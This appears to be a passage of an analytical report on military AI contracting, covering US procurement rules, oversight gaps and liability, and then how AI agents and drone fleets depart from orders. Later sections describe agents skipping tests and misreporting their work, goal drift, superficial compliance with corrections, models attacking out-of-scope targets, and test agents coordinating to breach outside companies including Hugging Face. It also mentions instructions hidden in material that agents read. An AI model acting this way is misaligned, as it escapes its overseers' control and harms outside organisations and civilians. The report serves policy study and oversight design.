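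| Software as a service | The vendor holds the usage logs, and users see their own inputs and results | Users run the program, and the vendor decides when to update it | Stop using the program |
| Subcontract through an integrator | The subcontractor, then the integrator | The integrator instructs the subcontractor | Press the integrator |

These are only defaults, and the parties can agree on other terms. The terms matter because a ministry cannot measure drift without records. A contractor-owned fleet might deliver 6,000 photographs in 30 days. A ministry clerk can calculate the share taken outside the ordered area if the contract requires coordinates for each photograph, but not if it requires only a monthly count of completed taskings.

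The ministry has the least direct oversight of work done by subcontractors. Most US government purchasing follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government is now rewriting. Part 42 of the *FAR Overhaul* makes the main contractor responsible for managing its subcontractors, and government reviewers normally look only at how well it does so. They can support the main contractor's oversight directly if the contract is in danger of failing, and they can put high-risk parts of a major weapon system under special surveillance. Otherwise, if the vendor of the fleet's image model changes it, the ministry has to ask the main contractor about the change, and the main contractor asks the vendor.

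Faults can also arise between companies. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes an exercise off California in which the US Navy struggled to coordinate drone boats from BlackSea Technologies that ran Anduril's Lattice software. The Navy halted work for a safety review. The two companies' software did not fit together properly, which Anduril said it later fixed. In another case, a September 2025 Army memo listed "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Anduril, Palantir, Microsoft and others. The Army could not control what users could see or do, though it says it mitigated the problems immediately.

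Contracts also limit what vendors can decide. According to press reports collected in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. It also includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. A no-veto term leaves lawful operational decisions to the buyer, but does not by itself entitle the buyer to the vendor's logs or training data. The vendor may have no way to find out whether the buyer respects the restrictions.

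### Why a commander cannot redirect a contractor

In US contracting, only a contracting officer, an official with written authority to sign and amend contracts, can change what a company must do under a contract. A commander does not have that authority, even one who outranks the contracting officer, and the company's crews answer to their employer. If the brigade commander tells the contractor to watch a second river crossing that the contract does not mention, the company can refuse, or it can do the work and claim extra payment. The rule protects Congress's control of spending, because a commander who could order any work from any contractor could also run up bills that Congress never approved.

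Under Part 42, staff who monitor a contractor must avoid any action that could let the company claim the government had waived or changed a requirement. An inspector who informally agrees to let a drone cross the boundary once could give the company grounds for such a claim.

Companies that send staff abroad with US forces are an exception. Clause 252.225-7040 of the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR obliges them to follow the regional commander's instructions on matters such as security, safety and dealings with local people. The commander can order a drone crew into a shelter, but cannot use the clause to send its drones to a new area. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026) requires officials to check that companies working under this clause register their staff in a tracking system called SPOT. Because SPOT tracks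 people, if six technicians run 200 software agents, it lists the technicians but not the agents.

Inflexible contracts can slow drift. If the contract names the original box, the brigade staff who want to add the road junction on day 10 must go through the contracting officer, and their request leaves a record. A contract for "reconnaissance as the brigade directs" lets them make the change with a phone call, but it also lets a lieutenant react to fog or a new threat within minutes. A ministry could keep some of this control and some of this speed by fixing the box, the dates and the permitted sensors in the contract and letting the brigade choose taskings within those limits.

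### From the statement of work to termination

The statement of work describes what the company must deliver. The ministry's limits belong there too, because the company has no contractual duty to respect limits that were left out. Officials can also use a contract for something it never covered. In 2003 the US Army obtained interrogators for Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq through an existing contract for information technology, which the Department of the Interior administered. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Interagency Contracting* (2005) that officials had not fully carried out their duties on these orders, which let the contractor, CACI, play a part in purchasing that normally belongs to the government.

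The contracting officer can amend, suspend or end the contract, but often works far from the operation. A contracting officer's representative watches the work on site and reports on it, but cannot change the price or terms. Under Part 7 of the *FAR Overhaul*, planners are to have someone nominated for this job as early as possible. The Defense Contract Management Agency, the Pentagon's specialist inspectorate, administers contracts that need oversight at or near a company's plant. But under the class deviation, the military organisation that buys a service on a base must administer that contract itself. A drone contractor that works from a base may therefore have little contact with the agency's specialists. Its contract must provide for surveillance of flight and ground operations, but a drone can fly safely while outside its assigned area.

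Performance measures work slowly and focus on delivery. Part 42 defines production surveillance as checking a contractor's progress and looking for anything that might delay it. Pentagon offices must do this for contractors with contracts in the two more critical categories, but not for those with only ordinary contracts unless the contracting officer asks. Agencies also rate contractors at least once a year, from exceptional to unsatisfactory, on technical quality, cost, schedule, management and the use of small businesses. An official could lower a company's technical quality rating for flying outside the order, but a 30-day mission would be over long before an annual rating, and the company then has 14 days to comment. The rating mainly affects future contracts, because agencies consult it when they choose suppliers.

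Audit rights are often less useful than they sound, because a contract audit under Part 42 examines a company's financial records to see whether its costs are acceptable. An auditor could find that the drone company billed for 200 taskings and flew 180, but would have no reason to ask where the 180 went. To check that, the ministry needs data rights, which are contractual rights to obtain and use the company's technical information. The ministry has to negotiate these rights before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. For the invented fleet, it would need the raw flight records, every version of the map boundary, each change to the model's threshold and the name of whoever made it.

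Companies have reasons to refuse, including trade secrets and the cost of storing the data. Toh and Ayoub point out that the Pentagon delegated maintenance of the F-35 fighter to its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and that this has made it hard to oversee repairs and control their cost. They also report that in 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked AI vendors to fill in worksheets about how they tested and protected their systems. A review a year later found that vendors tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

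A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 sets stricter terms for AI services used to develop the department's software. MeriTalk reports that providers must promise not to share government data or train outside models on it, and must let designated officials audit and monitor how the services are used. Development teams must record the models and versions they use, and a person must approve any change an AI makes to a safety-critical function. These terms are sensible for any military AI contract, but the instruction covers software development, so a brigade could not rely on it to obtain a drone company's flight records.

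A stop-work order halts some or all of the work while the government decides what to do. The standard clause, *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* (1989), lets the contracting officer stop work by written order for 90 days, or longer if both sides agree, and requires the contractor to comply immediately. But Part 42 makes the clause optional in negotiated contracts for supplies, services and research, and someone above the contracting officer must approve each order. Part 42's examples of reasons to stop work are advances in technology and changes of programme, which suggests that it was not written with emergencies in mind.

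Suppose the ministry notices the redrawn box at 9 a.m. and the signed order reaches the company at 3 p.m. At 200 taskings a day, the fleet would fly 50 more in those six hours, and eight or nine of them would fall outside the ministry's limits. That may not matter for unarmed drones but would matter a great deal for armed ones. Before the order expires, the contracting officer must cancel it, extend it with the company's agreement or terminate the contract.

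The rule on stop-work orders moved from section 42.1303 of the old regulation to 42.1003 of the overhauled one. The clause is still 52.242-15, but its text as published in March 2026 cites 42.1305 for instructions on its use, which are now in 42.1005. Pentagon contracting officers have had to use the overhauled Part 42 since 16 March 2026. The permanent rules are still pending. *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley, lists proposals for 20 parts in June and 16 in September, with a final set to follow. JD Supra's *DoD Seeks Contractors' Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul* adds that the changes affect only future contracts unless the parties amend existing ones, so two companies on the same base may work under different versions.

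The government can terminate a contract because the company failed to perform, or because it no longer wants the work, in which case it normally pays the company's costs to date. In June 2026 the council that writes the FAR proposed shorter deadlines for companies to submit their claims after termination, according to Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Proposes Shorter Deadlines for Contractors to Submit Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026). The main difficulty, which shorter deadlines would not solve, is that a government that depends on a contractor is reluctant to dismiss it. In September 2007 guards from Blackwater, a private security company, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square, by the Iraqi government's count. The State Department, whose diplomats they were protecting, renewed Blackwater's contract the following April. A senior official explained that the department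 could not operate in Iraq without private security firms.

Other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon uses to buy prototypes quickly, are outside the FAR, so the government has only the powers it negotiates. Spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited by Toh and Ayoub. Hegseth has made them one of two default methods for buying software. They can attract companies that would never accept a standard defence contract. With careful negotiation, the government can get better data rights than the standard clauses provide, but if it hurries, it may leave out the power to stop work.

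### Work that a contractor may not do

US law reserves some work, called inherently governmental functions, for government employees because it is "so intimately related to the public interest". Subpart 7.5 of the FAR is meant to keep contractors from performing these functions (*7.500 Scope of subpart*), and Part 7 of the *FAR Overhaul* makes agency heads responsible for this. Agency heads must also keep effective official control over the work that contractors do perform. The White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy listed combat and the command of military forces as inherently governmental functions in *Policy Letter 11-01* (2011).

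For tasks that fall between commanding troops and mowing the lawn on a base, the test is the discretion a contractor would exercise. Under the policy letter, a contractor may not make a choice that commits the government to one course of action among several unless officials have set a range of acceptable choices and keep meaningful oversight of the result.

Suppose an artillery battery fires at the vehicles that the hypothetical fleet reports. A lower threshold in the image model would then expose more civilian vehicles to fire. If an officer allows any threshold between 0.85 and 0.95 and reviews the errors each week, a contractor's engineer can pick a value in that range. If the engineer chooses 0.7 without the officer's approval, a company employee has decided how many civilian vehicles appear on the battery's list.

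Tasking raises the same issue. A contractor's employee who sends an unarmed drone to photograph a bridge the brigade has named is carrying out an instruction. But if the employee also chooses which of ten villages to examine more closely, and the battery fires only at what the drones find, that choice helps determine who comes under fire. A model update can also affect who comes under fire, for example by improving average accuracy while making the model worse at recognising ambulances. The vendor might release such an update without anyone there knowing that a battery relies on the model.

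None of these employees gives an order to fire, so a contracting officer looking for contractors in command positions will not find any. The ban also applies mainly to the agency that awards the contract, which must spot the problem in a written description of work months before anyone chooses a threshold. Barring contractors from tuning would go too far, because their engineers often understand the model better than anyone in uniform, and a badly tuned system is also dangerous. Under a workable boundary, the engineer would propose a change and report its effect on errors, and an officer with the authority to use force would have to approve it.

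### Relying on a contractor to interpret the battlefield

An officer needs information to decide whether to approve a change, and contractors increasingly supply that too. They were doing so before the current generation of AI. In February 2010, US helicopters attacked a convoy in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province and killed civilians, after a drone crew had followed the vehicles for hours. The Los Angeles Times, in *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), reported that the lead analyst who interpreted the drone's video for the crew worked for a contractor, SAIC. She had no authority over the strike, but the people who did relied on her team to tell them who was in the vehicles.

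Yilma Makonnen's essay *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) examines what happens when a company's software does this work. Like Maven, such software selects what its users see. Makonnen adds that outsiders cannot inspect how it does so, and that armed forces build their routines around it, which makes it hard to remove. A contract review can establish that the company delivered the service, but not how the software influenced what its users noticed.

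Makonnen offers no case in which a platform's ranking demonstrably changed a decision, and he grants that software may leave better records than analysts with telephones. But his point about contracts still holds, because a company may meet every term in the statement of work even if its targeting platform never displays a fenced-off school. A government could reduce its dependence on the platform by keeping some analysts who work from the raw data and comparing their lists with the platform's. These analysts cost money, and they are easy to cut because the two lists will agree in most weeks.

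### Paying for what someone can count

Suppose the ministry pays its drone contractor $100 for each completed tasking. The ministry can easily count completed taskings, but it can't easily measure how carefully the contractor checks each one against the order. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when one person has several tasks and pay depends on only some of them, stronger incentives draw effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

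In their model, a contractor chooses how much effort to put into a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. Here t₁ is completing taskings and t₂ is checking them. The ministry pays a fixed fee plus a rate β for each unit of measured output. The contractor increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns. For completing taskings, that point depends on β. Checking earns nothing, so the contractor does only as much as it would do anyway. If time spent on one task makes the other more costly, a higher β reduces checking. The best rate for the ministry is then

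β = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the ministry gains from a little more work on taskings and a little more checking, respectively. C₁₂ is how much extra work on taskings raises the cost of further checking, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more costly as the contractor does more of it. The contractor's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is how much luck, such as the weather, affects the count. The subtraction in the numerator matters most, because it means the rate should be lower the more the ministry values checking and the more the two tasks compete for time. The rate can fall to zero, in which case the ministry should pay a flat fee.

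In the hypothetical fleet, the contractor's staff work a combined 40 hours a day. Each tasking takes 10 minutes to run and 2 minutes to check.

| | With checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per tasking | 12 | 10 |
| Taskings per day | 200 | 240 |
| Payment per day | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| Taskings outside the order | 4 (2%) | 12 (5%) |

When the company drops the checks, it earns 20 percent more and the ministry's count improves by 20 percent, but the number of taskings outside the order triples. Nobody at the company has to intend this, since a manager asking the staff to work faster may be enough to cause it.

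The ministry could fine the company for each bad tasking it finds. Dropping the checks brings the company $4,000 a day and adds 8 bad taskings, so the expected fine for each would have to exceed $500 to outweigh the gain. If inspectors catch 1 in 50, the fine must exceed $25,000. If software compares every flight record with the ministry's order, a fine of a little over $500 is enough.

A flat daily fee removes the reward for haste, but it works less well for a company than in Holmström and Milgrom's model. They assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work without extra pay, which is plausible for a salaried analyst. But a company on a flat fee can raise its profit by employing fewer staff, and checking is again easy to cut. A company on a fixed-price contract also keeps whatever it does not spend. The problem therefore matters more since July 2026, when the US government updated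 its contracting rules to carry out an executive order that favours such contracts, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*.

Ownership also affects incentives. A company that earns $100 per tasking with the ministry's drones has an incentive to fly them until they wear out. If the company owns the drones, it pays for the wear but also controls the flight records. Holmström and Milgrom suggest separating tasks that are easy to measure from those that are not and giving them to different people. The ministry could pay the drone company per tasking and have its own salaried staff do the checking.

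### When tests of commercial models reached outside companies

Dividing the work also lets each party assume that the other has done the check. In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories entered outside companies' systems during tests involving Irregular, a contractor that assesses the security risks of AI models. These were tests of commercial models, not military operations, but the laboratories had a problem similar to a ministry's because they had delegated part of the work of setting limits.

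Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of them in April. Code from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came three to four months after the earliest test, but that interval includes the time before anyone noticed, so it does not show how long Anthropic knew. Anthropic in effect issued its own stop-work order by halting external cyber evaluations, which it announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

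A contract for such tests should name the party that confirms the test environment has no route to outside systems and the person who watches the agents while they run. It should also set a deadline for telling anyone whose systems an agent enters. The hypothetical fleet raises the same question of who is responsible for each check, since the ministry may assume that somebody has compared the box in the software with the ministry's order.

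### Who answers for harm

If an agent enters a company's systems by mistake, that company has no contract with the laboratory or the tester. Civilians harmed by a military contractor also have no contract with anyone involved, and have to rely on the courts.

After Nisour Square, US prosecutors charged individual guards, not Blackwater. The guards argued that the law used against them covered only contractors who supported the Defense Department, and that they worked for the State Department. The courts rejected this, and in 2014 a jury convicted one guard of murder and three of manslaughter. An appeals court overturned the murder conviction, but another jury convicted that guard of murder again in 2018. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020. In this case, prosecutors could identify the people who fired and the weapons they used. If a change to an agent's threshold had led to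 the deaths, prosecutors would have had to show which employee made the change and what that employee knew.

Victims can bring civil claims against the company itself. In a case that began in 2008, three Iraqi men who had been prisoners at Abu Ghraib sued CACI over its interrogators' part in their abuse. One jury failed to agree, but in November 2024 another found CACI liable and awarded the men $42 million. CACI had argued that the Army controlled the interrogators and was responsible for them. The men's lawyers replied that the Army's own manual made the company responsible for supervising contractor staff. CACI appealed to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, and how much the verdict helps later claimants depends on how the appellate courts rule.

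The dispute shows that the rule that commanders cannot redirect contractors can also weaken a company's defense in court. If its employees take orders only from their managers, the company will find it harder to claim that the army was in charge. But in 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed claims by other Abu Ghraib prisoners against CACI and another contractor, Titan. It reasoned that such lawsuits should not interfere with combat activities in which contractors work under military command.

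Companies that make equipment can also use the government contractor defence. The Supreme Court set it out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine pilot drowned because he could not open the escape hatch of his crashed helicopter. A manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

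A contract can specify an escape hatch's dimensions and the direction it opens, but it is much harder to specify precisely how an image model should classify every vehicle it might see. A vendor may therefore struggle to show that the government approved the behaviour that caused the harm. An integrator is in a stronger position if an officer signed off on a threshold of 0.7 after seeing the error rates. This gives contractors a good reason to ask an officer to approve such choices and to keep the signed approval.

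The duty to warn is less helpful because it covers only dangers that the company actually knows about, so a vendor that never tests how its model behaves in fog has nothing to report about it. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the Court's opinion, included the duty so that manufacturers would not gain by hiding what they knew.

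## How AI agents and fleets depart from their orders

An AI agent can depart from its orders without being broken or hostile. It may misread an order, or understand it correctly but go wrong in conditions its makers never tested. Some faults appear only after an agent has worked on a real task for days, and a vendor can't warn a government about faults it hasn't found. In a fleet, one agent's error can also spread to the others.

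### Misread orders and misleading measures

Engineers had to program the goals of older military software in advance, so it did not interpret orders. An agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes an order in plain language and works out what the order requires. Davidovic imagines a commander who says that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks which one. The agent could search every camera feed for a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing, although nobody programmed it to look for clothes.

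The same flexibility lets an agent misread an order. Suppose the ministry allows the 40 reconnaissance drones to photograph vehicles but not to identify civilians, and a brigade officer asks the fleet to "find out who is using the crossing". The officer only wants to know whether the traffic is military. The planning agent takes "who" literally and sends drones low enough to photograph faces and number plates. Every drone stays inside its permitted area, so a map of the flights would not show the violation.

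An enemy can make an agent misread an order without changing the order itself. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists planted intelligence, false sensor signals and instructions hidden in material the agent reads. For example, if a fleet has a genuine order to look for enemy officers, a forged report that they travel in ambulances could make it follow ambulances.

An agent that understands its order may still pursue whatever its operators measure instead. Suppose the integrator sets the planning agent to complete as many taskings as possible, and the software counts a tasking as complete when a sharp photograph arrives. If fog then covers the bridge, the agent can keep its count high by repeatedly photographing a clear stretch of road, while the brigade learns nothing about the bridge.

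Civilian users already report AI agents departing from their instructions. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents handled delegated work. One user asked a coding agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped instead. Another judged a customer-support agent by its speed, and it closed cases before customers confirmed that their problems were solved.

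### Unfamiliar conditions and long tasks

A model's error rate holds only in conditions similar to the examples it learned from. Suppose the fleet's image model, still set to a threshold of 0.9, learned only from summer photographs, and snow falls. It now reports 85 vehicles a day as military, but 45 of them are civilian, so 53 percent of its reports are wrong, up from 13 percent. The wrong reports still have confidence scores above 0.9.

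People can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Paul Scharre describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a detector to recognise US Marines on foot. They then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

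An agent can also stop following an instruction that it followed at first. It works from a running text, called its context, that holds the original order and everything that has happened since. If the ministry's limits take up 200 words and each tasking adds 100, then after 20 days and 4,000 taskings the limits are 200 words in about 400,000. Engineers often have the software summarise older text to save space, and a summary can leave out a limit.

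Researchers call the result goal drift. In Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025), agents received a goal in their standing instructions and then faced pressure to pursue a different one. The simulations ran past 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All the agents drifted to some degree, and they drifted more when the task required them to keep adapting over a long period. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting. Further tests suggested that one cause of drift is agents' increasing tendency to continue patterns in the text as it grows longer.

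Newer models do better than these. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that were told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent agents mostly kept to the goal under pressure, but when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from it, they often continued in the same wrong direction. How reliably a model put higher-priority instructions first was a poor predictor of whether it would resist this drift, so a ministry could not rely on a vendor's instruction-following score to judge that risk.

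The fleet could inherit drift if the contractor installed a better planning model on day 15 and gave it the old model's log. The log includes 150 visits to the road junction since the brigade redrew the box, and the new model may treat such visits as part of the job. Neither study tested anything like a drone mission, and both put agents under deliberate pressure, so they show that drift can happen but give little evidence of how often it would. Resisting drift also doesn't always make an agent safer, because, as *Inherited Goal Drift* points out, an agent must be able to hold a goal for long to sustain a long deception.

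### When the vendor replaces the model

An update can change an agent's behaviour overnight. Suppose the fleet's old model gave up on a tasking when cloud hid the bridge. The new one looks for another viewpoint, and 10 times a day it finds one outside the authorised box. Adding the usual 4 out-of-scope taskings brings the daily total to 14 of 200, up from 2 percent to 7. The vendor may regard the update as an improvement because the new model finishes more of its tasks.

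According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with the company's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software or a supplier that it relies on. Nobody had requested the attack, and the targets were outside the model's scope. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

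Astra's rate is more than four times as high, but the figures count completed attacks, so they reflect both how often a model attempts an attack and how often it succeeds. A less skilled model might attempt just as many and finish fewer. The rates also cannot be applied to a fielded military system, which may use a different model, with its filters on and narrower permissions. Most of the fleet's taskings offer no opportunity for a supply-chain attack, so multiplying 29.2 percent by 200 taskings would produce a meaningless number. Still, the comparison suggests that a ministry that has approved one model should not assume its successor will stay within the same limits.

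The problem recurred in OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release the model to the public in October after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A government that buys a model without access to such tests depends on the vendor to find faults like this before release and act on them.

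### Corrections that change little, and small steps that add up

Suppose the ministry discovers the redrawn box on day 11 and tells the fleet to stop watching the junction. The planning agent replies that it has understood and deletes the 30 daily taskings that name the junction. It then schedules 24 taskings of "the eastern approach", all of which produce photographs with the junction in the middle. The agent has followed the wording of the correction while changing its plan as little as it could. A planner that looks for the smallest change that meets a new condition can do this without any wish to resist.

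Sahoo describes a similar case in a hypothetical mission with eight surveillance drones. An enemy feeds the drones false signs of a valuable target, and the commander orders them to ignore the target. The agent that has gathered the most false evidence acknowledges the order but shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the target. The 40 percent figure is illustrative, not a measurement from a real fleet.

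Mittal and colleagues collected complaints about real agents. Of 6,623 reported failures, 11.5 percent involved an agent that departed from the agreed plan, and 10.3 percent involved one that gave a false account of what it had done. The complaints were mostly about coding and came from people who chose to post on Reddit, so these percentages do not show how often agents fail. The team also surveyed 73 experienced users, who thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice.

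Their memories were also unreliable. When asked to recall a failure, none of the 73 mentioned an agent that flattered its user too much, but when the researchers described such an agent, 13 of 16 people said they had met one. An armed force that learns about its agents by interviewing crews after a mission would probably miss many failures.

An agent can also depart from its orders through a series of steps that are each within the rules. Suppose the planning agent is allowed to share photographs with an allied army when they seem useful. Over three weeks it shares 900 pictures of one village. Each is harmless alone, but together they reveal which house an informant visits every Thursday. The ministry would have refused to release that information, and it can't take it back once the ally has it.

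### Sahoo's six failures and their older counterparts

Sahoo sorts the ways military agents escape control into six kinds and claims that four of them have no counterpart in traditional automation. Sahoo argues that a drone following fixed waypoints cannot misinterpret an instruction, and that a pre-programmed targeting system cannot absorb a correction. The last column of the table below adds a similar older case for each kind.

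| Sahoo's term | What goes wrong | Older counterpart, according to Sahoo | A similar older case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the operator | None | Airliner crash near Strasbourg, 1992 |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but barely changes course | None | Airliner crash at Nagoya, 1994 |
| Belief resistance | The agent gives its own evidence more weight than the operator's judgement | None | Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 |
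| Commitment irreversibility | Small permitted actions add up to something nobody can undo | Limited | Knight Capital's trading losses, 2012 |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent is out of date | Partial | Grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, 1995 |
| Cascade severance | Agents react to one another until the operator loses the group | None | US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 |

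The aviation cases are close matches. Near Strasbourg, the crew probably entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where 33 meant 3,300 feet a minute. The crash killed 87 people. At Nagoya, 264 people died after the crew pushed the nose down to land while the autopilot, which one of them had accidentally set to abandon the landing, adjusted the tail to push the nose up. On the 737 MAX, a system that relied on a single faulty sensor kept forcing the nose down, starting again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

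The 2010 market crash is an example of automated systems reacting to one another. US regulators found that in 14 seconds, high-speed trading firms bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts, largely among themselves, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Most of these firms' programs were working as their designers intended.

Sahoo's "none" is therefore too strong as a description of the outcomes, but it is more convincing about the causes. After each of these accidents, engineers could find the rule responsible and rewrite it, but no line of code makes a language model read "who" as a request for faces. Unlike an autopilot, an agent can also send a message saying that it has complied, and if the message is false, people may take longer to check.

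*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies to AI a long-standing safety engineering method for accidents in which nothing breaks. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component behaves as its designers intended. That covers several of Sahoo's kinds without a new category. But the study examines a simple arrangement with one controller and leaves systems of many AI agents to later work, so it is less useful for fleets.

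Belief resistance also raises a problem that better engineering may not remove, because the agent is sometimes right. Suppose an operator tells the fleet that a vehicle is an ambulance, but seven photographs show a rocket launcher on its roof. Sahoo would have the agent flag the conflict and then defer, unless the operator's order breaks a safety rule built into the system. This keeps people in charge but helps an enemy who impersonates the operator. Sahoo leaves that risk to separate monitoring, including a composite "Control Quality Score".

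The list lacks a category for an agent that pursues a measure of its aim instead of the aim itself, or for a model update that changes how an agent behaves.

### Errors that spread through a fleet

Suppose the brigade requires two drones to agree before it reports a vehicle as military. Each drone mislabels 1 percent of the 900 civilian vehicles that pass each day, so q = 0.01. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same vehicle only once in 10,000 times. But both drones run the same model, and whatever fools one will often fool the other. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

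P = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

| Correlation between the drones' errors (ρ) | Civilian vehicles reported per day, out of 900 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09, or about one every 11 days |
| 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 9, the same as with one drone |

Even at a correlation of 0.5 between the two drones' errors, the second drone removes only half of the errors, but a staff officer who assumes independence will think it removes 99 percent. Running the second drone on another vendor's model should lower the correlation, though not to zero if both vendors trained on similar pictures.

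Abnormal behaviour can also spread between agents. Sahoo describes a cascade in which one agent behaves oddly and its neighbours take defensive measures, which make them look odd in turn. In the invented fleet, a drone with a faulty compass might report impossible positions. Nearby drones treat the reports as enemy interference and stop accepting messages on the shared link, which also carries the contractor's corrections. Other drones then detect that those nearby drones have gone silent.

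Whether this dies out or spreads depends on how many more drones each affected drone sets off. If the average is 0.5, a single fault will affect about two drones in total. If it is 1.5, about 21 of the 40 will be ignoring commands after five rounds. Sahoo reports no measurements of such a cascade, so it is not an established risk for current drone fleets. But a fleet may pass a trial with five drones and fail with 40, since each drone in the larger group may have more neighbours to set off.

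### When agents give orders to other agents

An agent with a large task often splits it among other agents, called sub-agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explains one danger of this with an idea from the study of organisations. Subordinates have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without question. Current AI models have a wide one because they generally comply with anything that does not set off a safety filter. Each agent in a long chain may therefore pass on a bad instruction that a thoughtful person would have questioned.

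Even good instructions can also get lost as agents hand tasks to one another. If each handover preserves the ministry's limits 98 percent of the time, a chain of five will lose them in about one in ten tasks. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a request is technically allowed but ambiguous in context. This would slow a fleet down, and users complain about agents that ask too much. But Mittal and colleagues counted 276 failures in which agents took a consequential step without asking, and only 81 in which they asked needlessly.

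Sub-agents also need permissions, and the simplest way to provide them is to copy those of the agent above. Suppose the fleet's planning agent can steer drones, read the photograph archive and send messages to the artillery battery. It creates a sub-agent to label photographs and gives it all three permissions. The sub-agent has no authority that the planning agent lacks, so the chain of sets from A0 to An remains in order. But a labelling error can now lead the sub-agent to move a drone or message the battery, which it couldn't do if it could only read the archive.

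Narrow permissions do not fully solve this, because agents can combine them. A ministry might let one sub-agent read the archive and another send messages, but allow neither to do both. If the two can communicate, the first can pass archive photographs to the second, which can send them to outsiders. A review that checks each agent separately would approve both.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

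In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal security tests organised themselves and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As in the tests that involved Irregular, no military system took part, but it is the best-documented case of a large fleet leaving its assigned task, mainly because of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

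The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI must break into a program through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so agents assigned those programs had no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was also running them with reduced safeguards.

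| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to an internal software store that OpenAI's agents share |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic causes an outage. OpenAI investigates, pauses some tests and replaces the store, which erases messages that agents had left there |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts testing with tens of thousands of agents, and some soon begin leaving messages for one another again |
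| 9 July | An agent with a large computing budget starts to assign work to others |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds join in |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

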